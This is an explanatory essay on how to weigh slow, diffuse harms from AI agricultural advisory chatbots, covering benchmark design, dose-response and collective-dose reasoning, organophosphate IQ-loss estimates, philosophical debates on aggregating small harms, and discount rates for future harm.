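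This part of the benchmark could reduce slow harm, although it was designed for other reasons. A model that won't recommend a treatment until it knows the pest will recommend fewer pointless sprays, and most of the sprays in the hypothetical farmer's ten-day schedule are pointless. But the details that a model should ask for are the crop, the symptom, when it began, how bad it is, the growth stage, and what the farmer has already applied. These help with diagnosis but would not reveal a shallow well or a stream beside the field.

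### Experts and rules

Other developers check answers against expert opinion. Digital Green runs Farmer.Chat, an AI adviser that has handled more than 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green's reviewers correct sample answers and software then splits them into single facts. A test answer scores well if it contains the right facts and doesn't contradict them. On questions from the Indian state of Bihar, GPT-4o Mini included 26.2% of the expert facts before fine-tuning and 50.3% after.

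The researchers treat vague advice, such as "Apply fertilizer appropriately," as a fault. They want answers more like one of their sample facts, which is to give rice 60 kilograms of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting. A number is certainly more useful to the farmer, but the sample fact doesn't account for how much nitrogen the soil already holds, so a model could repeat it word for word to a farmer whose field needs less.

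The four reviewers are agricultural advisers and trainers with five to ten years of experience. They agreed with one another on more than 90% of doses and application rates. This is reassuring about their judgment of whether a dose suits the crop, but much less so about groundwater, because people with similar training can overlook the same risk, as the people testing Bangladesh's wells did.

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in Ghana that relies on explicit rules, using 1,240 simulated questions about pests. An answer complied only if it met every rule, including that the active ingredient is registered, that the dose is within the limit, and that the farmer waits long enough between the last spray and the harvest. A language model judged that 94% of the answers complied. The researchers had calibrated its judgements against those of human experts.

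Checking advice against rules like these catches some slow diffuse harms, those that regulators have already recognised and written into the rules. The waiting period before harvest protects everyone who eats the crop, each of whom might otherwise take in a little pesticide. Digital Green discards sample answers that recommend banned pesticides, some of which governments banned because they persist in soil or build up in bodies.

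### When the correct answer does the damage

Checking advice against a manual misses harms that regulators haven't recognised. By the Bengali benchmark's standard, an adviser in Guadeloupe in 1981 would have been correct to recommend the approved dose of chlordecone and incorrect to leave it out because it lasts for decades in soil.

Even a sound official fertiliser dose can do damage when enough farms use it. Suppose the recommended rate leaves 20 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare that the crop doesn't take up. This may hardly matter on one hectare, but if 10,000 farmers with a hectare each follow the recommendation, they leave 200 tonnes of surplus nitrogen in the district every year, and some of it will reach the water. A test that compares doses with the official manual would mark all 10,000 answers correct. It would mark a lower rate, suggested to protect the wells, as wrong, so a developer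 who trained a model to do well on the test could make the pollution slightly worse.

The test by Luo and colleagues comes closest to testing for slow diffuse harm, since they chose environmental damage because it tends to be delayed and have dispersed causes. But their list of harmful behaviours also comes from laws, so it is unlikely to include a legal dose of a legal fertiliser. They count how many answers adopt a harmful behaviour without estimating the damage that would follow, so an answer about one family's bonfire counts the same as one about a town's festival. None of the other tests described here estimates damage beyond the farm either.

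Two of the farming systems already produce some of the numbers that such an estimate would need. Digital Green groups farmers' questions by similarity and has found that about 20% of question types account for 70% of the questions. It uses these counts to decide which answers experts should review first. The Ghanaian system stores expert-approved advice and reuses it when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the rest of the case is similar enough. In the simulation, it reused stored advice for 59.6% of questions. If following one of those stored answers slowly pollutes groundwater, the system will keep sending it to farmers with similar cases, but its operators could count how many times it had been sent and correct it once for everyone who asks later.

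## Adding up small harms to many people

An operator that knows how often it has sent an answer can try to work out the total damage by multiplying:

total harm = people exposed × average harm per person

Multiplying the average harm by the number of people always gives the total harm, because an average is the total divided by the number of people. But nobody can directly measure the average harm from a trace of pesticide in well water. Researchers usually measure the exposure and estimate the harm from a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of a substance a person receives to the harm it does. The estimate then depends on the shape of the curve at doses too low to study directly. Even a correct total doesn't settle the moral question of whether small losses to many people can be as bad as one large loss to one person.

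### Straight lines and thresholds

Take an invented pesticide that can cause a fatal illness. If its dose-response curve is a straight line, every microgram that a person swallows per day adds 1 in 100,000 to the lifetime risk of dying from it, starting with the first. If the curve has a threshold at 5 micrograms, the body copes with that much, and only the excess adds to the risk. The expected deaths are then:

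| Exposure | Straight line | Threshold at 5 micrograms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people swallow 1 microgram a day | 10 | 0 |
| 100,000 people swallow 10 micrograms a day | 10 | 5 |
| 1 million people swallow 1 microgram a day on top of 4.5 from other sources | 10 extra | 5 extra |

If harm rises in proportion to dose, only the total amount swallowed matters. If doses below some threshold are harmless, it also matters how that amount is spread across people and what else they take in. A neighbour who drinks from the farmer's well probably eats sprayed fruit too, so other sources may already have brought them to the threshold.

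People also differ in how much they can tolerate. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100 micrograms, each extra microgram would push another 1% of people past their limit. The share of people harmed would rise in a straight line with the dose, even though each person is harmed only above a threshold.

Counting deaths rarely shows which curve is right. If 200,000 of the million people would die of cancer anyway, chance can easily move that number up or down by 400, which would hide ten extra deaths. Scientists therefore have to extrapolate from higher doses and from what they know of the biology.

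### Collective dose

Radiation experts call the sum of everyone's exposure the collective dose. They measure a person's dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, and a group's dose in person-sieverts. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice underlies most national radiation rules, puts the risk at about 5% per sievert in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 103, 2007). This figure covers cancer and inherited disease, weighted by severity, and assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose at low doses.

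Suppose 1,000 workers each receive 0.1 sieverts over their careers. Their collective dose is 100 person-sieverts, which at a risk of 5% per sievert gives 5 serious cases. Now suppose 10 million people each receive 0.00001 sieverts, about as much as they get from natural sources in a day and a half. Their collective dose is also 100 person-sieverts, so the same calculation gives 5 cases. But if radiation is harmless below some threshold above natural levels, the true number for this second group is probably zero.

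The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) advises against computing cancer deaths from "trivial individual doses" and says that adding up very low doses over long periods is inappropriate. Some members of a committee at NEA, the OECD's nuclear energy agency, had earlier called such sums "somewhat problematic". The reason is uncertainty about the effects of very low doses. A prediction of five deaths follows mostly from the assumption that risk stays proportional to dose at very low doses, though it can be mistaken for a finding.

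This can look inconsistent, because ICRP relies on the same straight line to add up the doses one person receives from different sources. Its later guidance also lists other assumptions, including that a low dose does as much harm when received slowly as when received at once. A critic might ask why the line is good enough for one person's doses but not for ten million people's.

The answer depends on what the sum is for. ICRP recommends collective dose for comparing ways of protecting people, and under its principle of optimisation, operators should keep down both the number of people exposed and the dose to each. Suppose two designs for a power station expose similar people to similar low doses. If harm rises in a straight line with dose, the design with half the collective dose should do half the harm, whatever the line's slope. This comparison doesn't require the 5% figure, which is needed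 to compare either design with a fatal accident.

A developer with little knowledge of toxicology can rank two chatbot answers about rinsing a spray tank by how much pesticide would reach drinking water. To compare the rinsing advice with advice about mixing concentrate in a shed, the developer has to estimate how many illnesses each would cause, which means relying on the part of the dose-response curve with the weakest evidence.

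An uncertain harm should still be entered at its expected value rather than as zero. If the straight line predicts 5 cases among the 10 million and the threshold predicts none, someone who thinks the two equally likely should expect 2.5 cases and publish that figure with the range from 0 to 5.

### Organophosphates and children's IQ

Organophosphates are insecticides that attack the nervous system of insects and, at high enough doses, of people. In 2011, three American research groups reported on whether much smaller doses during pregnancy affect a child's intelligence. Each had followed mothers and their children from pregnancy onwards.

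*Prenatal Exposure to Organophosphate Pesticides and IQ in 7-Year-Old Children* (Bouchard, Chevrier and colleagues, 2011) followed mostly Mexican-American farmworker families in California's Salinas Valley. The researchers tested the mothers' urine twice during pregnancy for the breakdown products of organophosphates, and later gave 329 of the children intelligence tests. After adjustment for the mother's education and intelligence and the quality of the home, a tenfold higher concentration was associated with a score 5.6 IQ points lower (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 9.0), with no sign of a threshold. Children in the most exposed fifth scored 7 points lower than those in the least exposed fifth. *Strength in Numbers* (Gray and Lawler, 2011) compares that difference to the one associated with a rise in blood lead from 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre.

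The two New York studies give weaker evidence of the same effect. Rauh, Arunajadai and colleagues (2011), in *Seven-Year Neurodevelopmental Scores and Prenatal Exposure to Chlorpyrifos, a Common Agricultural Pesticide*, measured one organophosphate in umbilical cord blood or the mother's blood. Among 265 children, each standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 1.4% lower IQ and a 2.8% lower working memory score. Engel, Wetmur and colleagues (2011), in *Prenatal Exposure to Organophosphates, Paraoxonase 1, and Cognitive Development in Childhood*, found mixed results. At twelve months, a tenfold higher exposure was associated with scores on a test of mental development that were 3.3 points lower among Black and Hispanic children but 4.8 points higher among white children.

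Three groups using different measures in different places all found some link with lower scores, which counts in favour of a real effect. But the body clears organophosphates within days, so one or two urine samples are a poor measure of exposure over a nine-month pregnancy. In the Californian study, exposure after birth showed no consistent link with IQ, and higher exposure at age one was associated with a higher IQ.

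#### Thirteen million IQ points

Bellanger, Demeneix and colleagues (2015), in *Neurobehavioral Deficits, Diseases and Associated Costs of Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals*, scaled these results up to the European Union. They divided the 5.4 million children born there in 2010 into six groups by their mothers' estimated exposure. They averaged the Californian slope of 5.6 points with a much lower one, 1.39, from the study by Engel and colleagues, giving the larger study more weight, and arrived at 4.25 points per tenfold increase. They assumed no loss below 65 nanomoles of breakdown products per litre of urine. For a mother with concentration c above that level, the child's loss is therefore

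4.25 × log₁₀(c ÷ 65)

For children between the 50th and 74th percentiles, the researchers used the concentration at the bottom of the range, 281, which gives a loss of 2.7 points per child. Across 1.35 million births, that adds up to about 3.65 million points. The six groups together lose 13 million points a year, or 2.4 per child. Bellanger and colleagues put the cost at €146 billion, mostly in lower lifetime productivity.

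Few parents would notice a loss of 2.7 IQ points. But if IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering every child's IQ by 2.7 points raises the share below 70, the usual line for intellectual disability, from 2.3% to 3.4%. The researchers estimate 59,300 extra cases across all six groups. These account for only €21 billion of the cost, so counting only diagnoses would miss most of it. *Calculation of the disease burden associated with environmental chemical exposures* describes a more extreme case, lead, where an estimate that included every lost point was nearly 200 times as high as one based on intellectual disability.

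The total depends heavily on the level at which harm is assumed to start. On a logarithmic curve, going from 65 to 130 nanomoles lowers IQ as much as going from 650 to 1,300. If the assumed starting level were halved, each of the 4.9 million children above the original level would lose another 1.3 points, and the total would rise from 13 million to about 19 million points.

The exposure figures are a bigger problem. Bellanger and colleagues give a range of 4.24 to 17.1 million points, but their table shows that they varied only the slope and kept the exposures the same. *Organophosphate Insecticide Metabolites in Prenatal and Childhood Urine Samples and Intelligence Scores* (Cartier, Warembourg and colleagues, 2015) reports a median of 43.9 nanomoles per litre in pregnant women in Brittany, an important French farming region, compared with the 281 assumed for Europe. Using the Breton exposures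 in the formula, with the same number of births, gives about 1.3 million lost points, a tenth of the published total.

The women in the Brittany study may not represent Europe as a whole, and they were unusually well educated. But other figures also make the European exposures look high. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals in Canada* lists an equivalent estimate for the United States of 1.8 million IQ points. With about four million American births a year, that is less than half a point per child. According to *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, the European measurements were also almost two decades old, and the EU has since ended the use of most organophosphates.

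Cartier and colleagues also found no evidence that exposure before birth lowered the children's scores. Their study had only 231 children, so the contradiction is weaker than it seems. Converted to the American scale, its best estimate for working memory is a loss of 1.3 points per tenfold increase, with a range from a loss of 3.3 to a gain of 0.8. That range is compatible with both the lower slope and no effect.

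Bond and Dietrich, in *Human Cost Burden of Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals*, reject the panel's whole approach. They object that the panel assumed organophosphates cause the loss, didn't explain how it chose its studies, and ignored at least five reviews that found the evidence unpersuasive. They think the true cost could be zero. Bond consults for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, but the complaint about how the panel chose its studies is fair. The panel put the probability of causation at 70% to 100%, and it didn't reduce its headline total to account for the chance that there is no effect.

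The figure of 13 million is probably much too high, mainly because of the exposures it assumes. But even with the Breton exposures and a 50% chance that organophosphates cause the loss, the expected total is over 600,000 points a year, which is not negligible.

### Many acts and one victim

Even if each rinsed tank were known to do a tiny amount of harm, the farmer could still say that one more rinse makes no difference to anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on "mistakes in moral mathematics".

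Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can now claim to have made nobody's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks it absurd that this should excuse them.

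Derek Parfit lists ignoring imperceptible effects, trivial effects and very small chances as mistakes. He also argues that you should judge a choice by the difference it makes, rather than by dividing the total equally among everyone who contributed. Suppose four people can rescue a hundred miners, and you could either be one of the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Your equal share of the miners would be 25, which seems better than saving ten. But if a fifth person is ready to take your place, all 110 people will be saved if you go elsewhere.

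That advice is awkward for the torturers' case, where no single choice seems to make a difference. Parfit's first solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He took this back four years later in *What We Together Do*, writing that "we never need to appeal to these effects" (Parfit 1988).

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that seemingly imperceptible harms work like purchases from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for a whole crate, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders. Similarly, if a torturer's victim feels fine at the start and is in agony at the end, and somebody asks after every turn of the switch whether it feels worse than at the start, the answer must change at some turn. Nobody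 knows which turn that will be, so each carries a small chance of doing noticeable harm.

Julia Nefsky replies in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that the victim's answer can change without the pain changing. "Worse" is vague, and in borderline cases the victim might answer either way about the same sensation. There may be no single turn that makes the difference, just as no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act that makes no difference can still be a real part of what brings about a harm, and that this can be reason enough not to do it.

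Kagan's argument works better for illness than for pain. Whether a person gets cancer is much less vague than whether an ache has got worse, and one more dose may be enough to make someone ill. But the chance that one rinse does this equals the average harm per rinse only if nobody knows how close the well is to a dangerous level. If a test shows that the well is far below a known threshold, one more rinse has almost no chance of hurting anyone.

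The developer can't use the farmer's excuse in any case, because its one decision covers all the rinses at once.

### Many victims and one death

Parfit's case is about adding up the effects of many acts on the same person, and every one of his victims ends the day in agony. It leaves open how to add up losses to different people. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises this question about the nuclear accident at Chernobyl and the toxic leak at Bhopal, where many people suffered effects that were allegedly slight, painless and imperceptible. The neighbours at the well may be in the same position.

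In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues against adding such losses together. He gives the example of Jones, a technician trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones's hand is crushed, and he is in great pain from electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if the station waits an hour for the match to end, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon says the station must free him at once, however many people are watching.

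His reason is that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and only individuals can reject a principle, each on their own behalf. Each viewer can complain only of missing fifteen minutes of viewing. Even if there are a million viewers, none of them has a complaint as large as Jones's.

The usual reply, which Alastair Norcross makes in *Comparing Harms* (1997), is that societies trade serious harm for small conveniences all the time. His example is speed limits. A much lower limit would save lives, yet most people think it permissible to keep the higher one so that millions of drivers can arrive a little sooner. A follower of Scanlon can answer that each driver both gains the time and runs the risk, so nobody is simply sacrificed for the others. That answer helps with roads but not with the farmer, whose neighbours share the risk from the tank and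 gain nothing from where the farmer rinses it.

Norcross's second argument needs only two premises. One is that for any harm, some number of slightly smaller harms would be worse. For example, a single death is less bad than a great many people becoming completely paralysed, which is less bad than a still larger number losing both legs. The other is that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. With enough small steps, the comparisons reach mild headaches, so some number of headaches must be worse than a death.

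Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a particular step in the chain or deny that "worse than" is transitive, and both are uncomfortable. But the argument leaves open how many headaches are needed. If each step multiplies the number of victims by ten and there are ten steps, the answer is 10 billion, more than the population of the Earth. A person could accept Norcross's whole argument and still think that no real group of people has enough headaches.

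Alex Voorhoeve proposes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He allows claims to be added up only if each is weighty enough compared with the gravest one at stake. A claim qualifies if a person could permissibly avoid that smaller loss rather than save a stranger from the larger one. For example, a person may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. No number of sore throats can outweigh a death, because a person may not let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat.

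This fits many people's intuitions, but it makes the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available. Suppose headaches count against a broken arm but not against a death. If the choice is between curing a vast number of headaches and curing one broken arm, we should cure the headaches. If we could also save a life, the headaches would no longer count, and the arm would rank above them, although neither has changed. Voorhoeve accepts this implication. Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) raises a different objection, based on risk. Roughly, a person can reasonably accept a minute chance of death to be rid of a bad headache. If a doctor offers a cure with that risk to enough patients, somebody will almost certainly die so that the others are spared a headache, which Voorhoeve's view was meant to forbid.

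### A certain loss and a small risk

Suppose one death costs 40 years of life. Spread over a million people, the same loss comes to 21 minutes each. It can be spread in two ways. Everyone might certainly lose 21 minutes, or everyone might run a one-in-a-million risk of losing 40 years. In expectation the three outcomes are equal, but the theories treat them differently:

| View | 21 minutes from each of a million people, compared with one death | A one-in-a-million risk to each, compared with one death |
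|---|---|---|
| Simple adding, as Norcross defends | Equally bad | Equally bad |
| Scanlon | The death is worse | Depends on whether complaints count before or after the outcome is known |
| Voorhoeve | The death is worse | Depends on the same choice |

These arguments by Parfit, Kagan and Nefsky are about whether each of the many people who contributed to an outcome did something wrong, not about how the three outcomes rank.

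The risk is a harder case than the certain loss because people can die from it. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Before the event, each person can complain only of a tiny risk, but afterwards someone may have been widowed and have a complaint as serious as any.

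Johann Frick argues for judging the complaints beforehand in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). For example, a vaccine that protects every child from a dangerous disease but kills one in a million improves each child's prospects, so parents can accept it knowing that some child will probably die. Without a rule like this, a society could hardly justify vaccinating anyone or building a road.

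But a developer that judged every risk separately in this way could overlook many deaths. Suppose a model gives bad advice on a thousand subjects, and each piece of advice exposes the same million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Nobody has a serious complaint about any single piece, but together they kill about a thousand people. A doctor can't tell which advice caused which death, just as nobody can name most of the people who die each year from arsenic in Bangladesh's wells. It is hard to see why either group of deaths should matter less for that reason.

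Often the developer can correct bad advice without choosing between these theories. In the example, the risk to each neighbour amounts to an average loss of 21 minutes of life, and the farmer could avoid it by walking for five minutes to rinse the tank somewhere safer. A single neighbour's complaint is stronger than the farmer's, so even someone who refuses to add up losses should want the better answer. The theories give different answers when fixing the advice about the tank means leaving the advice about the shed uncorrected.

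In that case, the total may not be enough to judge the harm. An average loss of 2.4 IQ points could mean that every child loses about that much, or that one child in ten loses 24 and the rest lose none. Engel and colleagues found some evidence that the effects of organophosphates differ with a gene that helps the body break them down, so we can't assume the loss is spread evenly. The total is the same either way, but on Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's views the two cases are very different, because a child who loses 24 points has a grave complaint.

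## Discounting harm that comes later

The neighbours who drink from the farmer's well may fall ill thirty or fifty years after the farmer first rinses a tank beside it. Economists usually count a loss that far off for less than the same loss today. They use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future loss shrinks, and call the result the present value:

present value = harm ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

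Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the harm. Small differences in r matter enormously over the time that a pesticide can spend in groundwater. For 100 units of harm in 50 years, the present values are:

| Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 50 |
| 2% | 37 |
| 3% | 23 |
| 7% | 3 |

All four rates have had influential backers, and governments have used the last three. At a discount rate of 7%, sparing one person an illness today would justify giving the same illness to 29 people 50 years from now.

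Inflation is a separate matter. As HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains, analysts should take it out of their figures before they discount anything.

### The Ramsey rule

A discount rate combines several reasons for counting later harm less. The usual way to separate them comes from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* in 1928:

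r = δ + η × g

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which discounts later welfare only because it is later. The growth rate g is how much more people can consume each year, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice as much to spend if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. If η is 1 and people get 2% richer each year, a lost pound counts for about 2% less for each year the loss is delayed, even with no pure time preference.

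The second term assumes that the victims will be richer than people are now. If they will be poorer, g is negative and their losses count for more. HM Treasury warns British officials that its rate may not suit projects whose costs fall on people in other countries, partly because growth rates differ so much. The same caution applies to discounting harm from a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya, Bangladesh and France.

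The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the *Stern Review* (2006), a report for the British government by the economist Nicholas Stern, which called for deep and early cuts in greenhouse gases. William Nordhaus, an American economist who favoured a slower start, answered in *A Review of the Stern Review* (2007) that the case for haste depended on a very low discount rate. Their assumptions were roughly these:

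| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | 100 units of harm in 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 50 | 25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 7 | 0.5 |

Harm a century away therefore counts about fifty times as much for Stern as for Nordhaus. Pure time preference (δ) explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates, though much of the argument that followed was about it. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ, his rate would still have been 4.1%. The other 2.7 points come from how much richer they expected people to become, and how much less they thought a loss would matter to richer people.

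### Whether lateness itself matters

Ramsey thought pure time preference was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The cut hurts as much as it would have the next day. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen ask readers to imagine learning that they must die of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At a discount rate of 5%, one death today counts for more than a billion deaths 500 years from now.

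John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, argues in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) that economists are usually right to discount future goods, such as bicycles or bags of rice, but that a person's well-being should count the same whenever that person lives. If people in the future have plenty of rice, another bag will benefit them less, but they will suffer just as much from the same pain.

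Nordhaus defends a higher rate by pointing out that people demand interest before they will lend or invest. He thinks a government that ignores this will spend their money in ways they would not choose. Matthew Taylor, in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, gives more everyday evidence, such as children counting the days to their birthdays and adults putting off going to the dentist. This is a fair point about people arranging their own lives, but a much weaker defence of the farmer, who is choosing when somebody else falls ill, and some of the people who will drink the water haven't been born.

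Kenneth Arrow's *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999) makes a better case. If later generations count fully and there are very many of them, people today may have to give up nearly everything for their sake. Partha Dasgupta showed how large the sacrifice could be by putting Stern's values into a simple model in which savings earn 4% a year and technology doesn't improve. The optimal savings rate in the model was 97.5% of income. Arrow concluded that morality allows people to favour themselves to some extent.

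One reply is that raising η to 3 in Dasgupta's model lowers the saving rate to about a third without changing δ, because it gives more weight to the fact that the people saving are poorer than their descendants. Parfit and Cowen also reply that if a sacrifice is too great, we should say that nobody has to make it, rather than pretend that the later harm is smaller. The farmer's five-minute walk to a safer rinsing place is a small sacrifice. The argument is also about how much people must do for their descendants, and Parfit thought that we may sometimes favour those close to us when handing out benefits, but not when inflicting grave harm.

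The last common reason to discount later harm is that humanity may not survive to suffer it. The Stern Review uses 0.1% a year to account for this risk, which implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century. This is a good reason to count later harm less, but it applies because the harm is less likely to happen, not because it comes later.

For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed over 200 economists who work on discounting. The median recommendation for the long-term rate was 2%, which more than three-quarters found acceptable. For pure time preference, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. Most respondents did not simply apply the Ramsey rule to their own estimates of its terms, so the agreement on 2% doesn't reflect agreement on the reasons for it. The survey also can't settle whether pure time preference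 is ethical, because economists have no special authority on that question.

### Lives and money

A lost pound matters less to people as they get richer, but a lost year of healthy life doesn't. For that reason, the British guidance of February 2026 discounted health at 1.5% a year instead of the standard 3.5%, leaving out the 2% that accounted for growing wealth. At those rates, a year of healthy life lost 30 years from now counted for 64% as much as one lost today, while a pound counted for 36%.

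*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a different method that gives nearly the same result. Analysts would put a price on each future year of health, raise that price as people get richer, and then discount it at the same rate as everything else. If the price rises 2% a year and the discount rate is 3.5%, a year of health loses about 1.5% of its present value for each year it is delayed. Every department would then use the same rate, but an analyst who forgets to raise the price will badly understate the harm of later illness.

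#### Why not wait?

The main argument for discounting health like money comes from Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin's *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983). Suppose a clinic can spend £1 million today to save 100 years of healthy life, at £10,000 each. If it invests the money at 3% for a year instead, it can save 103. The cost in present value is the same either way, so if later health counts as much as health today, waiting is better. But the same reasoning applies every year after that, so the clinic would never treat anybody, even after 50 years, when it could save 438 years of healthy life.

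If health is also discounted at 3%, the gain from waiting disappears. Hayden Holmes, also of the York Health Economics Consortium, observes that nobody can save health as they can money. Keeler and Cretin's argument doesn't depend on saving health, because the clinic saves the money that would have bought it.

The argument assumes that the price of saving a year of life stays the same. If that price rises as fast as the investment, the clinic gains nothing by waiting. The argument also assumes that someone can carry a budget forward for decades, which few health services can do. Most importantly, it is about when to spend money, and a rule that leads to unreasonable decisions about timing may still be a correct way to measure harm. A developer deciding whether to correct the advice about the tank has no such reason to delay, because waiting doesn't make the correction cheaper and lets more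 pesticide into the ground.

#### The years lost to an early death

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury, used to discount its DALYs at 3% a year. The 2010 edition dropped both the discounting and the extra weight given to years of young adulthood. The researchers wanted the DALY to measure how much health people lose, and left it to others to decide how much society should care about the loss. Since they weren't deciding when to spend a budget, they could set Keeler and Cretin's paradox aside.

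The change mattered most for the young. Under the old method, a baby who died 80 years early counted as losing about 30 years of life, and a 40-year-old who died 40 years early counted as losing about 23. The discounting began at the date of death, so any delay between drinking polluted water and falling ill did not affect it.

That older practice exposes a common mistake in comparing acute and slow harm, which is to discount only the slow harm. Take again the shed advice, which shortens one farmer's life by forty years, and the tank advice, which three decades later takes a day of health from each of 20,000 neighbours, or about 55 years in total. A discount rate of about 2.3% halves the later loss, and someone who discounts only that loss might compare 27 years with 40 and conclude that the shed advice is worse. But most of the farmer's forty years also lie in the future. Discounted at the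 same rate, they come to about 26, which makes the tank advice slightly worse.

### Uncertain rates and scarcer nature

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over the next century. Martin Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for later years. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The expected present value of a future harm is then the average of its present values at those two rates. For 100 units of harm in 50 years, these are 61 and 3, so the average is 32, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.3%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only 14. For harm 200 years away, the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average, and the equivalent single rate is about 1.35%.

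Christian Gollier, a French economist, objected that the same method can give the opposite result. If you average what a sum invested today will be worth in 50 years, the highest rate dominates. He and Weitzman resolved the disagreement in a joint 2010 paper, which found that the long-run rate does fall towards its lowest possible value once people plan their spending sensibly.

How far the discount rate falls over time depends on whether a high or low rate would last. Freeman and Groom looked at British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that its ups and downs were too small and brief to lower the rate much. The rate fell substantially only when they allowed for the possibility that growth would settle permanently at a lower level. On that basis, they recommend reducing the risk-free part of the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century. This is a small reduction compared with Weitzman's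 example, in which the two possible rates are very far apart and each lasts forever.

Damage to nature may call for a lower rate for a different reason. Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner's *Discounting and Relative Prices* (2007) starts from the fact that people can manufacture more and more goods, but can't manufacture more aquifers or bees. As natural things become scarcer compared with everything else, each one becomes more valuable. In a simplified form, the discount rate for an environmental good is

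r − (growth of other consumption − growth of the environmental good) ÷ σ

where σ is how easily people can make do with something else. Suppose r is 3%, consumption grows by 1.5% a year and the supply of clean groundwater stays the same. If σ is 1, the rate for groundwater is about 1.5%. If σ is 0.5, because clean water is hard to replace, the rate is zero, and a loss in 50 years counts as much as a loss today. If the supply also shrinks by 1% a year, the rate is about −2%, and later losses count for more.

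Freeman and Groom accept the reasoning but would rather apply it to the price of the environmental good than to the discount rate, as they would with health. Their default is for the price of what ecosystems provide to rise as fast as incomes, which matches the case in which σ is 1. They make an exception for things that nothing can replace. Irreversible damage raises other problems, and a discount rate is the wrong tool for them. Whether a well is replaceable depends on where it is. A town can often pipe in water from elsewhere, but a village may have no other source, so the same loss of groundwater could deserve quite different treatment.

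### Official rates

Governments have based their discount rates either on how much society prefers benefits now to benefits later, which the Ramsey rule is meant to estimate, or on what the money would have earned in private hands. According to HM Treasury, Britain switched from private returns to society's preference in 2003, when it also began to lower the rate for distant years.

At the start of 2026, the Green Book, the British government's manual for assessing its own projects, still used a discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growing wealth. The rate fell to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75. Following the Stern Review, officials assessing projects longer than 50 years also had to show the result without pure time preference.

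Freeman and Groom delivered their review in June 2026. They thought the assumed 2% growth was out of date, since it reflected the years 1949 to 1999, and cut it to 1.5%. They kept pure time preference at 0.5%, noting that good evidence on it is scarce, and raised η from 1 to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5 points because the chance of a severe economic disaster makes it worth putting more aside:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

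After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2% and added 1% for risk. This gives a recommended rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75, and 2.25% up to year 125. At these rates, 100 units of harm 50 years from now count as 25, up from 20 under the old schedule.

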